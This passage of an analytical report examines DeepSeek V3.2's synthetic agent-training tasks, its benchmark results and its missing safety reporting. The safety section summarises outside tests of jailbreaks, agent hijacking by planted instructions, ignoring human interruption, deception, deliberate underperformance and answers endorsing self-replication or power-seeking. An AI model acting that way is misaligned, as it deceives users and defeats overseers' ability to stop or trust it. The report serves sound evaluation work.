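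2. It wrote functions that would serve as the tools for the task. The trip planner has 15, including one that lists all hotels in a city and one that submits the finished plan.
3. It proposed a simple task, along with a program that solves it and a program that checks the result. The solution could use only the tools and ordinary logic, without direct access to the database, so that a model with the same tools could also solve the task. If the solution failed the check, the agent revised either program until it passed.
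4. It made the task harder in several rounds, updating both programs and adding tools where necessary.

In DeepSeek's example, the user wants a three-day trip starting from Hangzhou, from 1 to 3 October 2025. No city, hotel, restaurant or attraction may appear twice, and each day's hotel, restaurants and attractions must be in that day's city. On the second day, the rules depend on the price of the hotel. If it costs 800 yuan or more, the two restaurant meals must cost less than 350 yuan in total, both restaurants need a rating of at least 4.0, and the attraction must cost less than 120 yuan. If it costs 500 to 800 yuan, only one restaurant needs a 4.0 rating, and the attraction may cost up to 180 yuan. If it costs less than that, only one restaurant needs a rating of 3.2 or higher.

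A program can check a plan with a few comparisons, but finding one that passes is much harder. A city with 20 hotels, 50 restaurants and 20 attractions allows 980,000 plans for a single day with one hotel, two different restaurants and one attraction. This makes such tasks useful for reinforcement learning, which needs hard problems whose answers can be graded reliably with little compute.

However, the grading is only as reliable as the checker. The same agent wrote the task, the solution and the checker, so if it overlooked one of the user's conditions, its solution could still pass the checker, and V3.2 would be rewarded for plans that break that condition. DeepSeek mentions no human review of the checkers.

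DeepSeek then kept only the tasks that V3.2 solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. DeepSeek doesn't explain the filter, but in GRPO the rewards provide no training signal when every answer in a group fails. A task that the model never solves may also be faulty. Tasks near the cutoff still provide little training, because if the model succeeds once in 100 attempts, a group of 16 answers has only a 15 percent chance of containing a success.

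### Whether the synthetic tasks helped

DeepSeek tested the difficulty of the general tasks on a random sample of 50. V3.2-Exp, which had generated them, solved 12 percent on the first attempt. Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 34 percent, Gemini 3.0 Pro 51 percent and GPT-5 62 percent. With so few tasks, GPT-5's score has a margin of error of about 13 points, but its lead over V3.2-Exp is far too large to be due to chance. GPT-5 solved 82 percent within four attempts, so most of the tasks it failed on the first attempt were hard but solvable.

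DeepSeek also tested whether training on these tasks improves other skills. It started with V3.2 as it was after distillation and applied reinforcement learning on the general tasks alone, in non-thinking mode. Scores rose substantially on three benchmarks whose environments were not in the training data. One was τ²-bench, in which the model handles customer-service conversations with a simulated user. The others, MCP-Universe and MCP-Mark, test how well a model uses outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools.

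For comparison, DeepSeek used V3.2-Exp, whose reinforcement learning for agents covered only search and code and did not improve scores on the three benchmarks. This is weaker evidence than the gain over the starting model, because DeepSeek doesn't say that V3.2-Exp started from the same checkpoint. A better control would have been that checkpoint trained on search and code alone. The experiment also doesn't show how much the general tasks contributed to the final V3.2, which was trained on all the tasks together and whose main scores are for thinking mode.

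### The agent scores

DeepSeek compares V3.2 in thinking mode with three closed models. All scores are percentages, and a dash means that DeepSeek gives no score.

| Benchmark | What it tests | V3.2 | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Gemini 3.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 | Tasks at a command line | 46.4 | 35.2 | 42.8 | 54.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing Python software | 73.1 | 74.9 | 77.2 | 76.2 |
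| SWE-bench Multilingual | Repairing software in other languages | 70.2 | 55.3 | 68.0 | – |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | 51.4 or 67.6 | 54.9 | 24.1 | – |
| BrowseComp-zh | The same in Chinese | 65.0 | 63.0 | 42.4 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with search | Expert questions | 40.8 | 35.2 | 32.0 | 45.8 |
| τ²-bench | Customer service | 80.3 | 80.2 | 84.7 | 85.4 |
| MCP-Universe | Using outside services | 45.9 | 47.9 | 46.5 | 50.7 |
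| MCP-Mark | Using outside services | 38.0 | 50.9 | 33.3 | 43.1 |
| Tool-Decathlon | Long tasks with many tools | 35.2 | 29.0 | 38.6 | 36.4 |

V3.2 beats GPT-5 on six of the ten benchmarks, though by only 0.1 points on τ²-bench, and trails it on three. The result on the tenth, BrowseComp, depends on which of V3.2's scores is used. Gemini has scores on seven of the benchmarks and leads V3.2 on all of them. DeepSeek says only that V3.2 substantially narrows the gap in tool use and remains below the frontier models.

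These comparisons depend heavily on the test setup. On BrowseComp, at least a fifth of the questions took V3.2 past its 128K-token limit, so DeepSeek tried several ways to free up space once the text filled 80 percent of the window. Summarizing the work so far raised the score from 51.4 to as much as 60.2, with an average of 364 steps per question. Discarding the whole history of tool calls raised it to 67.6. Running independent attempts in parallel and choosing the one with the fewest steps gave a similar score, but took many more steps in total.

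Discarding the history is close to starting the question again, so the 67.6 partly reflects extra attempts. DeepSeek lists GPT-5 at 54.9 without any such technique. V3.2 is 3.5 points behind GPT-5 without context management and 12.7 points ahead with it. The score without context management is the fairer one to compare with GPT-5's. The 67.6 shows what a developer could get from V3.2 with a simple addition to the harness.

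On Terminal Bench, DeepSeek could not use thinking mode properly with the Terminus harness, because Terminus returns tool results as user messages. It got the 46.4 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, and also reports 39.3 with Terminus in non-thinking mode. The gap is due to thinking rather than the harness, since V3.2 scored 37.1 with Claude Code in non-thinking mode, slightly less than with Terminus. Thinking therefore added about nine points. DeepSeek does not say which harness produced the closed models' scores, so V3.2's 11-point lead over GPT-5 may partly reflect a difference in harness.

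Thinking mode helps less with software repair, adding only one point on SWE-bench Verified. It raises the MCP-Mark score from 26.5 to 38.0 and the Tool-Decathlon score from 25.6 to 35.2. DeepSeek calls non-thinking mode "slightly worse", which is accurate for the two SWE-bench tests but understates the gap on Terminal Bench, MCP-Mark and Tool-Decathlon.

DeepSeek tested all the models on MCP-Universe and MCP-Mark in its own environment, where it says the search and web-browser tools may differ slightly from the official ones. The models in its table were therefore tested under the same conditions, but their scores are not directly comparable with public leaderboards. V3.2 repeatedly checked its own work, which often took it past the context limit on parts of MCP-Mark. On τ²-bench, V3.2 played both the agent and the customer, and DeepSeek doesn't say which model played the customer when it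 tested competing models.

### Software repair in outside tests

V3.2 was tested independently on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, when the benchmark's own leaderboard ran current models with the same simple harness and instructions. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reports that V3.2 solved 70.8 percent of the 500 tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.2 each solved 72.8 percent, and the best model, Claude 4.5 Opus, solved 76.8 percent. V3.2 scored 2.3 points lower than in DeepSeek's test, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet dropped 4.4 points, so the gap between the two halved. DeepSeek's coding score therefore doesn't seem to depend on a favorable harness. DeepSeek's own tests with other harnesses and in non-thinking mode also gave scores between 72 and 74.

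The benchmark has become a poor measure of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently. Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them (about 82 tasks, or a sixth of the benchmark), mostly tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory. OpenAI did not test V3.2 for this, but V3.2 was trained on GitHub issues, which raises the question of whether it also saw some of the tasks in training.

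Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI also found that models scored significantly higher after it upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement in February, but in July its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. The leaderboard result shows that V3.2 was competitive on a widely used test, but differences of two or three points are weak evidence of which model is the better programmer.

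### General ability and practical use

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. Its page *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* gives the experimental model a score of 144, which ranked 10th of 142 models at its release. DeepSeek's August 2025 model scored 141, an Anthropic model from 15 October scored 143 and an OpenAI model from 7 August scored 146. The page identifies these three models only by developer and date. OpenAI released several sizes of GPT-5 on 7 August, so the 146 may not belong to the full model. The score of 144 supports DeepSeek's claim to be near the leading models, but it is for V3.2-Exp, which lacks the later agent training.

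Individual results on the same page vary much more. On Vending-Bench 2, where an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, V3.2-Exp ended with $1,034, compared with $459 for the Anthropic model and a loss of $31 for the OpenAI model. The best recorded score is $16,843. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, V3.2-Exp scored 39 percent and the OpenAI model 53 percent.

There is no direct measure of how well V3.2 handles long tasks. The evaluator METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026 METR had added DeepSeek-V3, R1 and the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, but not V3.2. In an earlier study, METR found that DeepSeek's models from mid-2025 were about as capable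 of autonomous work as the leading models of late 2024. V3.2 came later and had more agent training, so its horizon could be considerably longer than those of DeepSeek's earlier models.

Mowshowitz's *DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow* includes a few user reports, which are mixed. Jake Halloran, who tried V3.2 for about ten minutes, called it "gpt 5ish" and not quite frontier. Another user found it somewhat behind for everyday coding and too slow for conversation, while a third praised it for web research. Mowshowitz suggests that the big American companies put more work into common uses, which benchmarks may not capture.

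Measurements support the complaints about speed. On a reasoning test, one tester measured 30 to 40 tokens a second for V3.2 and an average output of 20,000 tokens. At that rate, an answer takes 8 to 11 minutes. Speciale averaged 47,000 tokens, or 20 to 26 minutes, though the test cost about $3 with Speciale, compared with $35 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Ordinary requests are much faster. Artificial Analysis's page *DeepSeek-V3.2* gives a median wait of 17.9 seconds before the answer begins in thinking mode and 2.25 seconds in non-thinking mode. Its median for large open models is 18.4 seconds, so V3.2's wait is typical.

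### What the V4 evaluation implies for V3.2

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro in May 2026. DeepSeek's figures put V4 Pro near models about two months old, but in CAISI's tests it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI chose its nine benchmarks, two of which were not public, before seeing the results.

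The gap varied greatly by subject. On three mathematics tests, V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 96 to 100 percent. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of translating software between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. On a cybersecurity test, they scored 32 and 71 percent, respectively.

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, point out that these two tests and ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, account for much of the overall gap. CAISI ran only part of the cybersecurity test on V4 Pro and estimated the rest. It also used one simple harness with a fixed token budget, while developers train their models in more elaborate harnesses. Brand and Lambert cite a gap of three to seven months between open and closed models, based on Epoch AI's index. Brand, who wrote most of the criticism, thinks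 open models are closer to the frontier than Lambert does.

CAISI's result is a reason to doubt that V3.2 matched GPT-5 in general. If V4 Pro, its larger and newer successor, only reached GPT-5's level, V3.2 would probably have scored below GPT-5 on the same tests. But CAISI gives no score for V3.2, and its tests differ from those on which DeepSeek claimed parity. V3.2 could equal GPT-5 in contest mathematics and still trail it in cybersecurity or on unfamiliar software tasks. V4 Pro looked stronger on DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks than on CAISI's, but only testing V3.2 and GPT-5 on the same independent tasks would show whether this is also true of V3.2.

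## What the reports say about safety, and what outsiders found

A safety evaluation of a model like V3.2 would normally test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or break into computers. It would measure how often the model refuses harmful requests, including ones that users disguise to get past its safeguards (jailbreaks). It would also check for misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving users or ignoring instructions to stop. The developer would then explain why it considered the release acceptable. When a model's weights are open, all of this has to happen before the release.

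### What DeepSeek published

DeepSeek's two reports contain nothing about safety. In the September report on V3.2-Exp, the company promises further real-world testing, but only to find limitations of the attention design. The limitations it lists in *DeepSeek-V3.2* all concern capability: world knowledge, token efficiency and complex tasks.

The only hint of safety work in the reports is the phrase "human alignment", DeepSeek's name for one part of V3.2's reinforcement learning. Alignment training can teach a model to refuse harmful requests or just make its answers more helpful or better written, and DeepSeek doesn't say what its training covered. It also hasn't published the rubrics for grading answers to general requests. Speciale probably had little or no alignment training, since DeepSeek trained it only on reasoning data.

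DeepSeek (2026) later added a seven-page model card for V3.2. It has a publication date of 17 April 2026 and an "updated" date of 6 January 2026, so at least one must be wrong. The card covers the architecture, license, intended uses and training data, but not risks. The nearest thing to a safety measure is a passage on removing personal information from the training data. The headings resemble those of the documentation form in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but DeepSeek doesn't mention the EU and gives no figures for computing power or energy, which the form also covers.

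The card says API customers must accept DeepSeek's terms of service, while people who download the weights are bound only by the MIT license. DeepSeek can in principle cut off an API customer who breaks its terms, but the MIT license doesn't restrict what people use the model for.

DeepSeek also says, in a general disclosure about its models, that it filters hate speech, pornography and violence out of its raw training data. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models quotes this disclosure in its *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. Such filters may make some harmful answers less likely, but only tests of the finished model can show whether they worked.

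DeepSeek had published more about the safety of R1. Its paper on that model, published in *Nature* in September 2025, discussed jailbreaks and how open models are particularly exposed to them. According to tech360.tv, which summarizes a report in the *South China Morning Post*, DeepSeek found R1 "relatively unsafe" without external risk controls. These controls are separate from the model, so a user who downloads the weights can leave them out. Less than three months after the paper appeared, DeepSeek released V3.2 and Speciale without any comparable discussion. Peer review may explain some of the difference, since the V3.2 reports did not appear in a journal.

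### The criticism and the replies

In Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, the journalist Shakeel Hashim called the release extremely irresponsible if DeepSeek had skipped safety testing. He points out that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all warned that their models were close to being truly dangerous, above all by helping novices develop bioweapons. Those companies can refuse requests, monitor use and ban customers, but users can easily remove the safeguards from a model with open weights. Hashim's example is the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. People discovered after its release that it could produce child sexual abuse material, and copies still circulate although the original is no longer offered. He also expects DeepSeek's silence to help American companies justify cutting corners on safety, and to strengthen the case for restricting chip exports to China.

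Zvi Mowshowitz objects as much to the lack of an explanation as to the lack of tests. In *DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow*, he notes that DeepSeek didn't include even one sentence saying it saw no need for safety testing. He also quotes David Manheim, who found no mention of misuse or safety in the model card. Manheim imagines asking the developers about safety tests and hearing only that the model is good.

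Hashim accepts that DeepSeek may have tested the model without publishing the results. There is some evidence that the company does such testing. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, relay a *South China Morning Post* report that DeepSeek had completed an internal evaluation of frontier risks. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources and could not establish the evaluation's scope or date. Its report appeared before V3.2 came out, so the evaluation can't have covered the final model.

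Chinese companies may also have reasons to stay quiet. Sarah Sun, who directs the nonprofit AI Governance Exchange in Singapore, told the newspaper that American companies publish risk reports partly to help raise money. In China, she said, a model with publicly known risks has a harder time with regulators and investors. A reader of Mowshowitz's post argued similarly that the Communist Party handles worries about technology companies in private and would not want a public debate. These explanations are reasonable, but they don't help someone decide whether to use V3.2.

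The other reply is that V3.2 wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. Hashim himself thinks this is likely, and he knew of few concrete cases in which DeepSeek's models had caused serious harm, apart from some reported cyberattacks. But he argues that a developer has to test each model to notice when one becomes dangerous. This defense is also hard for DeepSeek to use, because it claims that V3.2 performs comparably to GPT-5, whose developer is one of the companies that issued the warnings.

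### What the law required

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of such models must evaluate them, test them against attacks, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

DeepSeek hasn't published a figure for V3.2, but a common rule of thumb allows an estimate. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. V3.2 uses 37 billion parameters per token. The original V3 base model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, and the conversion to sparse attention added almost 0.95 trillion, for a total of about 15.7 trillion:

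$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (15.7 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.5 \times 10^{24}$$

This is about a third of the EU's threshold. The estimate leaves out post-training, the computation of attention, and any extra training between V3 and V3.1-Terminus. DeepSeek says post-training took more than 10 percent as much computation as pre-training, but gives no upper limit. For V3.2 to reach the threshold, everything left out would have to take almost twice as much computation as everything included. V3.2 was therefore probably below the threshold. If so, EU law did not automatically require a safety evaluation, although the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The Act's general duties, which took effect in August 2025, cover documentation, copyright and a summary of the training data, and are lighter for open-source models.

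China requires companies to complete a security assessment and register their algorithm with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. These assessments mainly cover prohibited content, and their results aren't published. DeepSeek may well have completed one for its own V3.2 service, but outsiders can't check what it covered.

Binding rules also require Chinese companies to label AI-generated content and report incidents. Reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* (2025), a rating of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, said these rules give Chinese firms more baseline accountability than Western ones on some points. Chang and Hsiao report that China's Cyberspace Administration also warns of more extreme dangers in version 2.0 of its AI security framework, such as systems that escape human control and seek resources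 to copy themselves.

### Outside tests of V3.2 and Speciale

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of the two December models, comparing them with up to 20 others. Most of the team work at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance or the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model responded unsafely, so lower is better. "Under attack" means the team applied jailbreak methods to the requests.

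| Test | V3.2 | Speciale | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harmful requests | 0.3 | 11.7 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| The same, under attack | 9.6 | 45.3 | 0.1 | 33.1 | 8.8 |
| Harmful science requests | 23.9 | 23.9 | 24.8 | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| The same, under attack | 21.8 | 55.3 | 1.6 | 51.8 | 15.6 |
| Environmental harm | 0.0 | 11.4 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
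| The same, under attack | 10.4 | 58.8 | 0.0 | 27.3 | 16.6 |
| Ignoring human interruption | 33.0 | 100.0 | 5.0 | 82.0 | 23.0 |
| Deception and manipulation | 59.0 | 60.7 | 22.0 | 64.4 | 58.9 |
| Catastrophic risks | 56.3 | 36.7 | 12.0 | 63.2 | 63.5 |

V3.2 refused nearly all harmful requests when the team asked directly. Judging by the scores, the team made about 300 general requests, and V3.2 gave a harmful answer to one of them and Speciale to 35. V3.2 ranked 13th of 18 models for resistance to attacks, and Speciale ranked last. V3.2 was about as resistant as Qwen3-235B, another Chinese open-weight model, and far less resistant than Anthropic's models.

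Tong and colleagues interpret Speciale's results as evidence of a trade-off in which stronger reasoning reduces safety. But Speciale also wasn't trained on the human alignment data used for V3.2, which is a simpler explanation. Someone would have to train a model on both long reasoning and alignment data to tell which explanation is right. If the simpler one is, then V3.2's alignment training taught it to refuse harmful requests, though DeepSeek never says so, and the company released Speciale's weights, which anyone can still download, without that training.

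Speciale gave fewer unsafe answers than V3.2 on two catastrophic risks, self-replication and seeking power. Tong and colleagues described scenarios to the models and had GPT-4o judge the answers. V3.2 gave unsafe answers in 83 percent of the self-replication cases and 50 percent of the power-seeking cases, compared with 10 and 7 percent for Speciale. The differences are large, but an answer about a scenario is weak evidence of what a model would do with real tools. The team doesn't explain why Speciale did better here after doing worse in other tests.

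The mass-harm category, which covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, is the closest to the critics' concern. V3.2 gave unsafe answers in 94 percent of these cases and Speciale in 91 percent, the two highest rates among 22 models. The rate was 59 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 47 percent for GPT-5.2. V3.2 refused almost all general harmful requests, which suggests that its safeguards depend heavily on how a question is asked. But the test doesn't show whether the answers were accurate or would help a novice, so it can't settle whether V3.2 was dangerous.

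Results for deception and manipulation were also mixed. V3.2 was deceptive in 63 percent of the relevant cases, the second-highest rate in the comparison. Speciale was more likely to hide its abilities by answering wrongly on purpose (65 percent, against 15 percent for V3.2). Most of these subcategories have only 20 cases, so smaller differences between the two models could be due to chance.

Some of the other numbers are hard to interpret. On science requests, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe answers 25 percent of the time when asked directly but only 2 percent under attack. Either the attacks made the model more cautious, or the judge counted some ordinary scientific answers as harmful. Tong and colleagues also report failure rates of 49 percent for V3.2 and zero for Speciale on an agent test that uses photographs, although both models accept only text. The large gap in refusals is more credible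 because it appears in several sets of requests.

Another test, reported in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), used V3.2 to plan a robot's actions. Without external safeguards, an average of 41.9 percent of malicious instructions led to the harmful outcome under five kinds of attack, compared with 47.7 percent for GPT-4o. The most effective safeguard reduced V3.2's rate to 15.1 percent. Developers who build on V3.2 can therefore make up for some of its weakness, but a malicious user has no reason to install one.

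Two other evaluations deserve little weight. Promptfoo (2025), which sells security testing, sent more than 1,600 test prompts to V3.2-Exp. The model passed 91 percent of the tests on intellectual property theft but only 24 percent on malicious code. The company reports three critical findings in one place and no critical vulnerabilities in another. EuroSafeAI's *AI Safety Alignment Certificate* (2026) gives V3.2 a D, with an overall score of "NaN / 100" (NaN means "not a number"). The score for resisting historical revisionism, which would have been the most relevant to political censorship, is "undefined". The other three scores average 73, which would earn a B on the certificate's scale, so the D probably comes from the missing value.

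### Tests of earlier DeepSeek models

There is better evidence on censorship for V3.2's predecessors. On 30 September 2025, the day after V3.2-Exp came out, CAISI published an evaluation of R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarizes the results:

- **Jailbreaks:** with a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.
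- **Agent hijacking:** agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.
- **Censorship:** the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

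The announcement quotes the US Secretary of Commerce celebrating American dominance over "adversary AI", but the gaps in the security tests are too large to be explained by its tone. They don't apply directly to V3.2, though, because the jailbreak and hijacking figures are for R1-0528, which CAISI considered the most secure of the three models, while V3.2 descends from V3.1 and had new post-training. Comparing the 94 percent with V3.2's 9.6 percent in the Beijing test also doesn't show that DeepSeek fixed the problem, because the two tests used different requests and attacks.

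The agent hijacking tests are the ones that most need repeating on V3.2. When the model works as an agent, it acts on web pages and tool results, where an attacker can plant instructions. DeepSeek reports no test of whether V3.2 ignores such instructions.

Chinese researchers had raised concerns about the older models too. Chang and Hsiao describe a Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory study that highlighted R1-0528 and a March 2025 version of V3 in warning that AI systems might copy themselves to other machines without human oversight. The Chinese organization Concordia AI now monitors 15 developers, including DeepSeek, for cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. Concordia's first report covered the third quarter of 2025, before the release of V3.2 and Speciale.

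### Ratings of the company

Company ratings mostly measure what a developer discloses and how it is organized, so they are limited evidence of how one model behaves. The Future of Life Institute (2025) gave DeepSeek a D in December 2025, with a score of 1.02 out of 4.3. It had stopped collecting evidence on 8 November, before the release of V3.2. For one of the safety benchmarks behind the grade, it used R1, which scored 0.48 out of 1, compared with 0.93 for GPT-5 and 0.90 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The reviewers did note that DeepSeek's employees had become more outspoken about frontier risks and that the company had helped write standards for them.

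In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, DeepSeek fell to an F with 0.47 points, eighth of nine companies. The drop can't be attributed to V3.2, because the panel and the list of indicators had changed. The index also assesses risk testing on each company's current flagship, and its evidence went up to 3 June 2026, after the release of V4. The reviewers mainly criticized DeepSeek for having published no safety framework, meaning a policy that sets out which risks a company tests for and what it does if it finds them. That criticism does apply to V3.2. DeepSeek was also among the companies that did not answer the institute's survey in either round, so unpublished safety work could not improve its grade.

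Stanford CRFM scored DeepSeek's transparency using documents about R1 and V3. On the first 15 indicators, which concern training data, DeepSeek earned 4 points for describing its synthetic data and the purpose of its data filters. It lost points for not identifying its main data sources or explaining how site owners can opt out of its web crawling.
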